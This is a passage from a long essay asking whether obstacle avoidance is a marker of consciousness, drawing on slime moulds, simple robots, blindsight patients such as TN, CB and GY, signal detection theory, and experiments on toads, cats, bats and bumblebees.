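Chris Reid and colleagues tested this in 2012 by placing slime moulds in front of a U-shaped barrier with sugar behind it. The sugar drew them into the U, where simply moving towards food would have left them stuck, like Allen in front of its wall. On clean ground they usually got out and reached the sugar. Far fewer reached it when the researchers had already covered the ground with slime, so that a slime mould's own trail no longer stood out. The slime moulds on clean ground had apparently escaped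 by avoiding places they had already been.

This solves a problem that Allen's pushes could not, but it fits the definition of obstacle avoidance poorly. The slime mould does change its movement because of something it senses, but it avoids its own trail rather than the barrier, which it can touch any number of times.

The trail still functions as a memory, although it lies outside the body. The slime mould also stores information internally. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes how the tubes that make up its body thicken near food, leaving a lasting record of the food's direction. The review defines memory as any means of storing and retrieving information, so no neurons are required. Meertens and colleagues' definition of awareness also includes storing and retrieving information, and the slime mould meets that part of the definition better than a Braitenberg vehicle that avoids obstacles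 far more cleanly.

Plant roots also get around barriers. When a root growing downward meets a stone, it bends and grows along the surface, then turns downward again once its tip passes the edge. It responds to touch and gravity, and doesn't need a map of the stone. Because the root usually touches the stone before bending, this is closer to the tortoise's escape than to avoidance.

### From the behaviour to the mechanism

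These examples show that avoiding obstacles takes very little machinery. Even the successful cases need less information than step 2 of the argument suggests. A Braitenberg vehicle uses the difference between two sensor readings, and a bee in a tunnel can steer using only the difference between two image speeds. Each difference depends on where a surface is relative to the body, but neither requires separate information about the surface and the body.

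Observers can easily overestimate how complex a mechanism is when they see it only from the outside. Brooks warned in 1986 that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment, and that the observer may have read the complexity into the behaviour. Braitenberg thought that inventing a machine is easier than working out from its behaviour how it works, and that people who try to work this out tend to guess something too complicated. Grey Walter calculated that a brain with only two cells could operate in seven ways, depending on which cells were active and which was driving the other. He thought an observer could identify four of these by watching, but would have to interfere with the brain to identify the other three.

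Grey Walter's robot tortoises each had a headlamp that went out when the light sensor detected a light. In front of a mirror, a tortoise would detect its own lamp, switch it off, lose sight of it, and switch it on again, so the lamp flickered and the tortoise jigged. Grey Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition. Holland doubts that the tortoises even moved this way, since the photograph that supposedly records it looks more like a tortoise approaching a reflected light, bumping into the mirror, and backing away.

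But animals may use more than the simplest mechanism that could produce their behaviour. A cockroach would need hardly any brain to follow the rule about turning away from a touch, and Ritzmann and colleagues say that fairly simple reflexes could explain most, if not all, of the behaviour in their corridors. Yet when they showed the cockroaches stripes moving in the opposite direction to the one the rule dictated, only 60% followed the rule. Cockroaches were also more likely to tunnel under a shelf in bright light (42 of 56 trials) than in the dark (35 of 61).

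Damage to the brain also changes how cockroaches deal with obstacles. *Comparative Neuroanatomy of the Lateral Accessory Lobe in the Insect Brain* describes experiments in which small lesions in one region disrupted most of these behaviours, and a lesion on one side affected turns in both directions. So the cockroach's brain combines touch with vision and other information, even though two sensors and two wires could handle the task. A walking insect also has to coordinate six legs, a problem that wheeled vehicles don't have and that the computer model Walknet addresses. An animal may therefore be using much more than the simplest mechanism that could do the task.

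These machines also don't show that a simple mechanism lacks experience. Most people are sure that Elsie felt nothing when it hit a chair, but they would have been just as sure before learning how the circuit worked. Their confidence comes from their views about which things can have experiences. On the first-order theories of Dretske and Tye, experience requires finely detailed perception and thought, and a tortoise with a single switch in its shell has neither. Someone who believes that even the simplest information processing involves a trace of experience would attribute some to the tortoise, even though it has only two vacuum tubes.

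If simple machines have no experience, as is commonly believed, they make obstacle avoidance a weaker marker of basic consciousness, since 256 logic gates are enough to produce it. More elaborate present-day robots do not change that. Avoidance could still be a useful marker among animals, but to find out we would have to look at how they avoid obstacles, because avoidance alone is compatible with almost any mechanism.

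## Do people avoid obstacles they are not aware of?

Unlike bees, people can say whether they noticed an obstacle, so researchers can compare these reports with how well people avoid it. If people reliably steer round obstacles they do not experience at all, then the state that guides avoidance need not be conscious, even though the people themselves are.

Testing whether people avoid obstacles they are not aware of requires good measurements of both avoidance and awareness. Measuring avoidance takes enough trials and a fair estimate of how often people would avoid the obstacles by chance. Researchers usually measure awareness by asking people what they saw, but someone who says "I didn't see anything" may have had no experience of the obstacle, had a faint one and hesitated to mention it, or had one and forgotten it. In the best-known cases, one of the two measurements tends to be better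 than the other.

### Walking without a visual cortex

Most signals from the eyes enter the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, through the primary visual cortex (also called the striate cortex, or V1) at the back of the head. People who lose all of V1 generally say they are blind.

Humphrey (1974), in *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex*, describes a rhesus monkey called Helen who had lost almost all of her striate cortex to surgery. He studied her intensively for eight years, during which she regained an effective but limited ability to guide herself by sight. According to *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage*, she could not recognise faces or food. Humphrey concluded that she had permanently lost "focal" vision, which identifies what one is looking at, but had kept "ambient" vision, which guides movement through the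 surrounding space. She did not show this ambient vision at first, so for some time she could do more than her behaviour showed.

Helen's behavior is good evidence that a monkey can avoid obstacles with very little striate cortex, but poor evidence about awareness, because she could not report whether she consciously saw the furniture.

The case of a man known as TN could help answer this question. In 2003 he had two strokes five weeks apart. The first damaged the visual cortex on the left side of his brain and the second damaged it on the right, but his eyes still worked. *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), by Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues, reports that brain imaging found no functioning visual cortex. De Gelder adds, in Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*, that tests found no sign that TN could consciously see even large targets.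 In daily life he used a white cane and needed someone to guide him round buildings.

The researchers put boxes, chairs and other office clutter in a long corridor and asked TN to walk down it without a cane or guide. One of them followed in case he fell. TN edged between a wastepaper basket and the wall, went round a camera tripod, and reached the far end without touching anything. When they questioned him, he insisted that he had simply walked along the corridor. He was not aware of having seen or avoided anything.

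This walk is a weak measurement of avoidance because the published descriptions cover a single course and do not report how often an unguided walker would clear it by chance. One clean walk can still be informative if the course is hard. On a hypothetical course with six obstacles, an unguided walker with an independent 50% chance of clearing each one would clear all six on only 1 walk in 64. But the real odds depend on how much of the corridor the clutter blocked, and we cannot tell from one walk how often the man would repeat it.

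TN might also have heard the obstacles. CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly*, a summary from the European Union's research information service, says that the corridor was quiet apart from footsteps, and calls echolocation extremely unlikely but impossible to rule out. Footsteps produce echoes, and blind people are generally more sensitive to them than sighted people are. Kolarik, Scarfe and colleagues, in *Blindness enhances auditory obstacle circumvention*, mention their earlier experiment in which blindfolded sighted people made clicking sounds and got round an obstacle on 67% of trials. But that obstacle was a panel 2 metres tall and 60 cm wide, with a foil surface to reflect sound. A wastepaper basket or a tripod would return a much weaker echo. So hearing probably doesn't explain TN's whole performance, but blindfolding him and rearranging the corridor, as experimenters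 did with bats, would test this.

TN's report is hard to interpret too. He gave it after the walk, so he may have forgotten something. He also didn't notice his own sidesteps, though he presumably felt his legs moving and his body turning. If he could feel this without registering that he had gone round a tripod, he might also have had some faint visual experience without registering it.

The brain scans also don't settle whether TN had any visual experience. *Conscious visual abilities in a patient with early bilateral occipital damage* describes a 21-year-old man who had no striate cortex because of damage present at birth. He could tell with perfect accuracy which way a field of dots was moving, except at very slow speeds, and he said he could "see" the motion. His brain had developed around the damage, whereas TN lost his visual cortex as an adult, so the two men may well differ. But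 the 21-year-old's case shows that someone can lack striate cortex and still report visual experience.

Blindsight also doesn't guarantee good avoidance. GY, the most thoroughly studied blindsight patient, lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident at age eight. He can score close to 100% when he has to say which way something is moving on his blind side. But *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, by the philosopher Ian Phillips, quotes him recalling that as a boy he "literally used to walk into lamp-posts".

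### Reaching past unseen objects

Reaching across a table is easier to measure than walking down a corridor, because an experimenter can move the obstacles and repeat the trial dozens of times. It also bears on an influential theory of vision by David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, who proposed that the cortex processes visual information along two routes. The ventral stream, which runs along the lower part of the brain, is used to recognise things, and its results can be conscious and last in memory. The dorsal stream, which runs along the upper part, unconsciously guides movement from moment to moment. On this theory, the dorsal stream guides the hand around a coffee cup on the way to the telephone.

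McIntosh and colleagues, who studied the patients with left visual neglect described earlier, also tested a man with visual extinction. People with this condition can usually report a single object on either side, but miss one when there are objects on both sides. When the man reached between the obstacles, he adjusted his reach to their positions even on trials when he could not say whether they were there. The case is useful because the same man sometimes reported the object and sometimes did not.

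Striemer, Chapman and Goodale (2009), in *"Real-time" obstacle avoidance in the absence of primary visual cortex*, tested a patient called CB. Damage to his primary visual cortex had left him blind in the left half of his visual field (hemianopia). When he reached forward, the path of his hand still depended on where an obstacle stood on his blind side. Goodale said in a press release from Medical Xpress (2009) that the patient seemed as surprised by this as the researchers were.

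In a second experiment, CB had to wait two seconds without being able to see before he reached. His hand then did not adjust for the obstacle on his blind side, so the information that had guided it earlier was available only briefly. This matters for the four-step argument because a person with an ordinary experience of a cup can close their eyes for two seconds and still reach around it. CB apparently could not, so his avoidance is not evidence of a lasting record of where the obstacle was.

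CB was only one patient, and Ross, Schenk and colleagues did not find the same ability in six others (*Avoiding unseen obstacles*, 2016). All six had lost part of their visual field after a stroke. Each reached past one or two small Lego towers to touch a strip of card 36 cm away, while looking steadily at a fixed point. Each tower stood 60 mm or 100 mm from the midline. The researchers measured how far the hand moved away, on average, when a tower stood at 60 mm instead of 100 mm.

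This measurement can distinguish avoidance from guessing. A patient who sees no tower might infer that it is on the blind side and swing the hand the other way. Ross and colleagues included trials with no tower to discourage this guess. Even a patient who guessed the side correctly could not work out from seeing nothing whether the tower stood at 60 or 100 mm.

The patients' hands moved over by an average of 12.4 mm when there was one tower on the sighted side, but by 0.11 mm when it was on the blind side. Healthy people of similar age shifted by about 10 mm on one side and 9 mm on the other. With two towers, the patients' figures were 10.8 mm on the sighted side and 1.3 mm on the blind side. They never reported being aware of a tower on the blind side. None of the six shifted reliably away from an unseen tower, and one moved significantly towards it.

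Six patients are too few to rule out a small effect. The published averages and their margins of error are compatible with a true average shift of up to about 6 mm with one tower and up to about 4 mm with two. So the experiment is good evidence against normal avoidance on the blind side, but weaker evidence against any avoidance at all.

One of the six had some sight left on her blind side. When asked to guess where a dot had appeared there, she pointed farther out for dots that were farther out. She also pressed a button faster when an unseen dot accompanied a seen one (339 milliseconds on average, compared with 397). But she did not adjust her reach to avoid the towers. CB, by contrast, avoided obstacles on his blind side but could not point to targets there. Avoiding obstacles and pointing to targets therefore seem to use at least partly different information, and neither is a general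 test of what a person's visual system has registered.

Ross and colleagues suggest that CB may have relied on other areas of visual cortex that his stroke had spared. The alternative is a route through older structures below the cortex, especially the superior colliculus, which receives signals directly from the eyes. De Gelder and colleagues found evidence that this route can affect behaviour. They had a patient press a button whenever a square appeared on his sighted side. A grey square on his blind side at the same moment made him faster, but a purple one did not. They had chosen a purple that stimulates only one type of light-sensitive cell, which sends no signals to the superior colliculus. But speeding up a button press takes less information than steering a hand between two towers.

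People with damage to the dorsal stream have roughly the reverse problem. They can see and describe objects but reach for them inaccurately, a condition called optic ataxia. Ross and colleagues cite studies in which such patients failed to adjust their hands to the positions of obstacles, and *Optic ataxia as a model* describes a selective deficit of this kind in a patient called M.H. Together with the people who avoid obstacles they can't report, these patients are evidence that avoiding an obstacle and reporting it are at least partly separate abilities.

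Obstacle avoidance and conscious perception may not be entirely separate in healthy people. *The Effect of Similarity* found that an obstacle's colour affected how people reached past it. On Milner and Goodale's theory, colour is processed mainly by the ventral stream. The paper concludes that avoidance may be less automatic and less unconscious than researchers had assumed, though it allows that the dorsal stream might also process some colour.

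Brain damage also impairs obstacle avoidance in many patients. In *Perceptual and locomotor factors affect obstacle avoidance in persons with visuospatial neglect*, Aravind and Lamontagne (2014) had twelve patients walk through a virtual environment while obstacles moved towards them. Eight collided with obstacles that came from the neglected side, from straight ahead, or both. McIntosh's patients did much better, but they were reaching between stationary objects, which gave them more time and didn't require them to predict where an object would be next.

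### Pedestrians who missed the money

Healthy people often steer round things that they cannot describe a moment later. Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson (2014), in *Failure to see money on a tree*, studied this on a university campus. They first put a signboard on a path and watched 141 people go round it without anyone walking into it. A little farther on, when the sign was behind the walkers, a researcher asked them whether they had passed any obstacles and then, if necessary, whether they had passed a signboard.

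Among the people who agreed to answer, 10 of the 27 who were talking on a mobile phone did not know that they had passed a sign, and neither did 15 of the 90 who were listening to music or using no device. Only 59% of those who swerved within 5 feet of the sign knew it had been there, compared with 82% of those who moved earlier, although people who swerve late might be expected to be especially aware of the sign because they had suddenly noticed it. Only 17 of the people who answered had swerved that late.

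These walkers may have seen the sign and forgotten it within seconds. Hyman and colleagues therefore ran a second study with something people would probably act on if they noticed it. They clipped three dollar bills to a branch and bent it over a narrow path at head height, so that anyone who didn't move their head would hit it. Only 12 of 396 people did, and this 97% avoidance rate is far above chance. But only 4 of the 63 people using a phone and 66 of the 333 others stopped to look at the money or took it.

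Hyman and colleagues treated stopping or taking the money as evidence of awareness, and did not question the walkers. That makes forgetting a less likely explanation, but someone could notice the money and keep walking, perhaps because they were late for a class or suspected a prank. A more important problem is that the obstacle was the branch, and a person can see a branch but miss the banknotes among its leaves. The study therefore shows that people can avoid an object without noticing something interesting about it, but not that they can avoid an object without any awareness of it.

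Failing to notice something is different from failing to experience it. A person looking for their keys may have them in plain view on the desk without picking them out. We could naturally say that they did not see the keys, but also that the keys were part of what they saw. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, distinguish six meanings of "failing to see" and argue that experiments can tell them apart. A person who walks around a signboard while talking might have no experience of it, experience a vague shape at the edge of attention, see a board without recognising what it is, or see and recognise it and then forget. Only the first would be avoidance without experience, and asking the walker a few steps later cannot distinguish this case from the others.

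In experiments published in 2025, the same four researchers questioned people more directly. When people said they had not noticed an unexpected object on a screen, the researchers asked them to guess something about it, such as its colour or which side it had been on. As a group, they guessed better than chance, so they had taken in more than their first answer suggested. It is much harder to establish whether they had also experienced more.

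### Obstacles felt on the face

Some people have known that an obstacle was there but apparently been wrong about how they knew. Some blind people can tell when they are approaching a wall, and many of them used to describe feeling pressure on the face. Psychologists called this ability "facial vision". In 1944 Michael Supa, Milton Cotzin and Karl Dallenbach, at Cornell University, tested it by having blind people and blindfolded sighted people walk towards an obstacle. The walkers said when they first detected it, and then went as close as they could without touching it. Covering the skin of the face did not remove the ability, but plugging the ears did, because the walkers had been hearing the obstacle.

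Later experiments with similar tasks found relatively few collisions, and blind people generally did better than sighted people wearing blindfolds. Kolarik and colleagues made the task harder by asking people to walk round the obstacle, so that they had to find its edges as well as judge its distance. Most attempts succeeded. Eight blind people with no training in echolocation collided less often than the blindfolded sighted group and moved more smoothly.

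The feeling on the face has two possible explanations. Hearing the wall may have produced a sensation like pressure, in which case the blind walkers described their experience correctly and were wrong only about its cause. Or they may have had an experience of sound and misdescribed it as one of touch. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Michael Gordon argued in 2000 for taking the second possibility seriously. They think that ordinary people can hear something of the shape and distance of nearby surfaces, that this affects their experience, and that most of them would nevertheless deny it. If so, people can be wrong about their experiences even while they are having them.

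This weakens any argument that depends on taking reports at face value. If someone can experience echoes and sincerely deny it, a person who denies seeing a chair may have some experience of the chair. But doubts about reports are not evidence of a hidden experience. Schwitzgebel and Gordon's example is persuasive partly because people can check it by closing their eyes and listening as they bring a hand or a book towards their face. TN had no comparable way to check what he had seen.

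Evidence from touch is more relevant to the other half of the claim, which concerns awareness of one's own body. In 1983 Jacques Paillard and colleagues described a woman who had lost feeling in one arm after brain damage. While blindfolded, she could not tell when someone touched that hand. But when the researchers asked her to point to the place with her other hand, she came close, which surprised her. They called this a tactile analogue of blindsight.

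The case suggests that information about where something is on the body can guide a movement even when the person denies any feeling there. However, it involved one patient, and she was pointing to a touch rather than avoiding an obstacle. As with TN and CB, the interpretation also depends on whether the denial was accurate. If it was, a movement that depends on the position of a person's own hand does not show that the person feels the hand.

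### What a denial is worth

Researchers usually study this problem with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from unreliable evidence. In this theory, the visual system produces some signal on every trial, even when there is nothing to see, because nerve cells fire at random. An obstacle makes the signal stronger on average. The person says "yes, I saw something" only if the signal exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

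Suppose that the signal averages 0 without an obstacle and 1.5 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A person who sets the criterion halfway, at 0.75, will say "yes" on 77% of the trials with an obstacle and 23% of those without. A more cautious person with the same eyesight, who sets it at 3, will say "yes" on only 7% of the trials with an obstacle and almost never without one. Someone who only counted the "yes" answers would wrongly conclude that the cautious person could hardly see the obstacles.

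Now suppose that the experimenter presents two intervals, with an obstacle in only one of them, and asks which it was. The cautious person no longer needs a criterion and can simply choose the interval with the stronger signal. The difference between the two signals averages 1.5 and has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The proportion of correct choices is therefore:

proportion correct = Φ(1.5 ÷ √2) = Φ(1.06) ≈ 86%

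Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. So the same person denies seeing an obstacle on 93% of trials and picks the right interval 86% of the time. This looks just like blindsight, but the person could also have weak conscious vision and be reluctant to report it. In a published debate, Phillips and Block call this the problem of the criterion.

The reaching experiments have the same problem. Averaging the position of the hand over many trials can reveal a very weak signal, but a cautious person who is asked "were you aware of an obstacle?" after each reach can say "no" every time. The experiments may therefore measure avoidance more sensitively than they measure experience.

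In the late nineteenth century Boris Sidis showed people letters and figures from too far away for them to make out. People complained that they could not see the characters, but guessed them well above chance. Sidis thought this was evidence of a second self that perceived what the waking self could not. By 1960 the psychologist Charles Eriksen preferred a simpler explanation, that people consciously perceived the characters well enough to guess them but too weakly to acknowledge seeing them. This explanation encourages the view behind the objective measure described earlier, that choosing better than chance shows awareness.

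Many researchers thought blindsight refuted that view. Lawrence Weiskrantz, who named the condition, concluded that one cannot tell whether people are consciously aware of an event just from how well they perform. Phillips thinks this was a mistake. In his view, blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision, different in kind from normal vision, and patients don't acknowledge it because they are unusually cautious about saying they see anything on the blind side.

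One of his best pieces of evidence is that GY's answers depended on how the question was worded. GY nearly always said no when experimenters asked whether he *saw* a light on his blind side, but when they asked whether he was *aware* of anything, he said yes almost everywhere they tested. Someone with no experience at all would have no obvious reason to answer the two questions differently.

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau suggest that patients may learn to detect some side effect of the stimulus, such as an eye movement it triggers. GY could then know that something had appeared without consciously seeing what it was. Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, particularly high-contrast, fast-moving ones, but deny that this awareness explains how well patients perform. They also mention a patient who reported awareness more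 than half the time in tasks where the patient was merely guessing, and another, DB, who sometimes did better when the experimenters arranged conditions so that he reported no experience.

Their main evidence comes from an experiment in which the experimenters weakened the images on GY's normal side until he chose correctly about as often there as on his blind side. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials on the normal side and only 3% on the blind side. In terms of the invented example, if the images were equally easy to detect on both sides, GY's criterion would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations higher on the blind side to produce this difference. That is a very large gap for one person in one experiment, and Michel and Lau point out that people with normal sight are not very good at using different criteria for different places.

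The experimenters also let GY bet money on his choices. He bet high as often on his blind side as on his sighted side, so he was not generally timid about the blind side. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely there. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall without knowing which answers were right. Phillips can reply that GY's experiences on the blind side are so unlike normal seeing that he does not count them as visual, or that he said what he thought people expected. Michel and Lau find it hard to see why either would affect his reports but not the size of his bets.

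The dispute also concerns stationary images. Signal detection theory uses how well a person picks which of two intervals contained an image to predict how well they can say whether an image is there. The prediction held for GY's normal side and for moving images on his blind side. For stationary images on his blind side, he did worse than predicted. Phillips attributes this to GY's criterion for saying yes drifting from trial to trial, which would make his answers less consistent without making his vision worse. Michel and Lau ask why the criterion should drift only for stationary images. They suggest that a person who has no experience of the image has nothing to keep the criterion steady.

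The difference between moving and stationary images also matters when comparing tests of avoidance. The chairs in TN's corridor stood still, but their images moved across his eyes as he walked, and motion is what patients with blindsight most often say they are aware of. The patients in Ross's experiment kept their heads on a chinrest and their eyes on a fixed point, so the images of the towers hardly moved. This makes the experiment better suited to showing avoidance without awareness, but the patients didn't avoid the towers.

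Michel and Lau object more generally to treating above-chance performance as awareness. A person can beat chance over hundreds of trials without having perceived the stimulus on each one. They add that a signal in the brain need not come with any experience. For example, nerve cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, and nobody has a faint experience of an elephant when they do. They therefore propose that a signal may have to pass a threshold before the person experiences anything, separate from the threshold that determines what the person says. If they are right, the cautious person in the invented example might have had no experience on most trials. But they acknowledge that nobody can tell from answers alone which threshold was responsible, so their proposal needs other kinds of evidence.

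Phillips's argument is about deliberate choices, such as GY's decisions about which way something moved, and sets aside movements that the visual system may adjust automatically. CB's reaching could well be one of those movements, so someone could agree with Phillips about GY and still think that CB's hand avoided an obstacle he did not experience. *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (Phillips, 2021) discusses vision for action separately, and argues that researchers should assume perception is conscious until they have good evidence that it is not. This rule would put the burden of proof on anyone who took CB's denial literally. If applied to a bee, it would also favour the claim about obstacle avoidance from the outset, although it comes from a debate about creatures that everyone agrees are conscious.

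Even if CB did have some faint experience, it might not have guided his hand. Michel and Lau make this point about blindsight in general, arguing that a vague impression that something is there cannot explain how a patient tells a vertical line from a horizontal one, because the impression is the same for both. Similarly, a vague impression of something on the left could not explain why a hand swings wider for an obstacle at 60 mm than for one at 100 mm. The experience would have to include the obstacle's position.

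## Does avoiding an obstacle require perceiving its surface?

The patient CB adjusted his reach to where an obstacle stood, so his brain must have had some information about its position. Many creatures avoid obstacles without representing a surface at a particular place. They turn away from a signal that the surface causes, such as an echo or a patch of moving light. Step 3 of the argument says that the creature is aware of surfaces, so it might not apply to a creature that only reacts to signals.

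### Signals and surfaces

Suppose that a robot sends out a click and picks up an echo 10 milliseconds later. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second and has to go out and back, so:

distance = 340 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1.7 metres

A robot that turns whenever this figure drops below 1 metre will avoid most walls. But the figure contains very little information about the wall. If the sonar picks up echoes from a cone 30 degrees wide, this echo could have come from anywhere along an arc about 90 cm long. It could also have come from a chair leg or a person just as easily as from a wall.

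Now the robot rolls 20 cm forward and the reading falls to 1.5 metres. A robot that only compares readings with a threshold treats this as a new number, but one that represents the surface can account for its own movement and work out that the surface hasn't moved. If the reading had fallen to 1.3 metres, it could work out that the surface had itself moved 20 cm toward the robot. In a room where nothing else moves, both robots might steer equally well.

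An experimenter can test whether behaviour follows the signal or the surface's position by changing the signal while leaving the position alone. Srinivasan and his colleagues did this by moving the walls of their tunnel, and the bees followed the signal.

Bats sometimes fly into large walls that they have detected by sonar, according to *Why bats fly into walls* (2020). Researchers at Tel Aviv University attributed the collisions to an error in perception rather than a limit of the bats' hearing. If bats represent walls, they can represent them wrongly, which could explain the collisions. But the collisions alone don't prove that bats represent walls, because a bat that turned only in response to certain features of echoes would also hit any wall whose echoes lacked them.

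### Where does perception begin?

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that perception begins with perceptual constancy, which means tracking a stable property of a thing while the sensory signal from it changes. When a friend walks towards you, the image in your eye grows, but you don't see your friend growing. *Do we have Unconscious Perception?* (Stanbury, 2020) divides Burge's criterion into three conditions. The state must begin with stimulation of the senses, involve constancy, and belong to the individual, not merely to a mechanism inside the individual such as the visual system. On Burge's view, a creature that responds to its surroundings without constancy is sensitive to them but does not perceive them.

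Burge holds that a perception, unlike a mere sensory response, can be correct or incorrect. *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity* reports that he credits human infants and many animals with perception. But his criterion excludes some successful avoidance. For example, a bee that steers only by time to contact is not tracking the size or distance of anything.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* raises the objection that his arguments rely too heavily on vision. Sonar shows why this might matter. An echo's delay depends on distance, not loudness, so a robot gets the same reading from a loud echo off a wall as from a faint one off a chair leg at the same distance. If we call this distance constancy, a timer is enough to produce it. We could instead say that the robot is reading a single feature of the signal, but then it is harder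 to say what constancy would be for a creature that navigates by echo.

In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), the American psychologist James Gibson argued that animals perceive surfaces directly rather than constructing them out of signals. He held that the light reaching a moving eye already has a structure that depends on the slant, distance and edges of the surrounding surfaces, and that animals pick up this structure without building an internal picture. In his account, animals perceive surfaces together with the actions those surfaces allow, such as walking on them or hiding behind them, which he called affordances. On this view, a bee in a tunnel perceives an opening to fly through, even though it has no figure for the distance to either wall.

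On Gibson's view, much ordinary avoidance involves perceiving surfaces, whereas on Burge's view much of it may not. Even if Gibson is right, such avoidance doesn't by itself establish phenomenal consciousness, because he thought of perceiving as keeping in touch with the world, not as having experiences. His view is most persuasive when the light reaching an animal at that moment carries all the information it needs. It has more difficulty explaining animals that act on information they can no longer pick up.

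### Toads and the real width of a gap

Toads will go round a fence to reach food on the other side. Collett (1982), in *Do Toads Plan Routes?*, put live mealworms in a clear container behind a row of thin upright rods and recorded which way toads went. David Ingle had noticed in 1971 that a toad turns towards its prey at the end of a detour, but the toad might have been looking at the prey again. Collett therefore placed the worms either 10 cm or 22 cm behind the fence and added screens that hid them as soon as the toad set off. The toads still turned roughly towards the worms, and both the length of the first leg and the size of the turn depended on how far away the worms were, so the toads must have stored that distance before they started.

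Collett also tested what toads register about the fence, as well as the prey. He gave them a choice between pushing straight at the worms and going through a gap to one side. A wider gap attracted more toads, which could mean that they responded to its real width or to the angle it took up in their view. That angle changes with the toad's distance. A 5 cm gap straight ahead takes up about 37 degrees from 7.5 cm away, but only 19 degrees from 15 cm. Collett started toads at both distances and found that a gap of a given width in centimetres attracted them about equally often from either, while a gap of a given angle did not.

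This is size constancy, and it fits Burge's second condition well. To get the real width from the angle, a toad has to take distance into account. Toads might instead compare the gap with the spaces between the rods beside it, since that ratio stays roughly the same at any distance. This explanation is closer to Gibson's view. In another test, Collett flanked one gap with thin, closely spaced rods and another with thick, widely spaced ones. A toad using the ratio should have preferred the first gap, but the toads had no preference.

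Toads make poor use of this information. When Collett put a second, unbroken fence behind a fence with a gap, toads headed for the gap on about half of the trials, although the second fence blocked the way. When he joined the ends of the two fences to make almost a cage, they went in just as often. The toads did detect the rear fence. When the front fence had two gaps, they tended to choose the one on the same side as a gap in the rear fence. They did this even when the worms were between the fences, so that they didn't need to pass through the rear fence to reach them.

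Collett concluded that toads have detailed information about the layout in front of them but don't combine it to work out whether a route is clear. They follow a rule, roughly "aim for the nearest gap", whether or not that route will work. So a toad can represent the width of a gap without understanding what will happen when it goes through.

### Obstacles that are no longer there

A cat's hind legs reach an obstacle after its head has passed over it, so the cat cannot watch them clear it. McVea and Pearson (2006), in *Long-Lasting Memories of Obstacles Guide Leg Movements in the Walking Cat*, tested how long cats keep the information that guides this step. They let two cats step over a block with their forelegs, then stopped them with a dish of food. While each cat ate, the experimenters lowered the block flush with the floor. When the cat walked on, its hind legs stepped high over the empty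 space. One cat did this after more than three minutes and the other after ten. CB's adjustment, by contrast, had disappeared after two seconds.

The cats could not have been reacting to the block, because it was gone. But they might have stored only an instruction to make the next step a high one. McVea (2006), in *Short- and long-term flexibility in the locomotor system of the cat*, gives four reasons for thinking that they stored more:

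- They stepped higher after a tall block than after a low one.
- They raised the paw more steeply when it started closer to where the block had been.
- When there had been two blocks and the experimenters lowered one, the cats usually put the paw down between the two positions or stepped over both. They rarely moved it through the space where the lowered block had stood.
- Occasionally a cat changed the path of its paw in mid-step. One paw stopped and reversed just before the block's old position.

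The second reason has since become weaker. Pearson, Arbabzada and colleagues built a computer model of a cat's hind leg and found that the leg's mechanics could contribute to the steeper path (*Leg mechanics contribute to establishing swing phase trajectories during memory-guided stepping movements*, 2015).

The long memory also depends on more than sight. Pearson said in Live Science's *Feline Memories Found to be Fleeting* that cats stopped before their forelegs had crossed the block remembered it for only a few seconds, so perhaps the hind legs were repeating what the forelegs had done. This could explain why the cats stepped higher after a tall block, but it less easily explains why a paw would reverse in mid-step near the block's old position. The best explanation is that the cats stored roughly how high the block was and where it stood relative to them.

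Bats also respond to obstacles that have been removed and fail to avoid new ones. *Echolocating bats can use acoustic landmarks* recounts observations Donald Griffin published in 1958. Bats leaving a cave crashed into a barricade newly placed across its mouth, although they were calling as they flew. In a laboratory, Griffin moved a large board so that the opening beside it switched sides. A bat that knew the room flew into the board where the opening had been, while making about 20 calls a second. *Perceptual Modalities Guiding Bat Flight in a Native Habitat* found that some bats in the wild kept turning at roughly the place where a familiar obstacle had stood after researchers took it away.

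These bats were not simply reacting to current echoes, so they must have stored something. It could have been a route with a bend in it rather than the position of a surface, since a memorised route would produce the same turns and crashes. *Echolocating bats can use acoustic landmarks* also describes an experiment that rules out a fixed route. Three big brown bats learned to fly in near darkness through a hole in a net, with a camera tripod 10 cm to the left of the hole. The experimenters regularly moved the hole and the tripod together. When they moved only the tripod, the bats repeatedly crashed into the net beside it, so they had learned where the hole was in relation to the tripod. But they might have done this by simply aiming just to the right of the loudest echo, since the tripod's echo was more than 100 times as powerful as the net's.

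*Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing* (Finger, Eveland and colleagues, 2025) reports more direct evidence that bats remember places. The researchers trained Egyptian fruit bats to land on a perch, then occasionally moved it by 15 or 30 cm. The bats often missed it after a 30 cm move in the light and after a 15 cm move in the dark. When they missed, they pointed their sonar at the perch's old position. They had started from three different points in the room, so one memorised sequence of turns would not have been enough. But bats might remember a place to land better than an obstacle to avoid.

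### Recognising a shape with a different sense

A creature that represents a surface, not just the signal from it, might be able to recognise that surface through another sense. Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka (2020), in *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*, tested this with cubes and spheres. Some bees learned by touch, in the dark, which shape held sugar solution. Others learned in the light, behind a barrier that let them see the shapes but not touch them. The researchers then tested each group using only the other sense, and both could still tell the shapes apart.

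A bee that had stored only a visual image would have had nothing to compare with what it felt in the dark, so the bees must have stored something about shape that both sight and touch could use. It may have been much less than a complete shape, since "has corners" would be enough to tell a cube from a sphere. The experiment shows that bumblebees can represent a property of an object separately from any one sense, but the bees were looking for food, so it doesn't show that they do this when avoiding obstacles.

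### Which animals perceive the surfaces they avoid?

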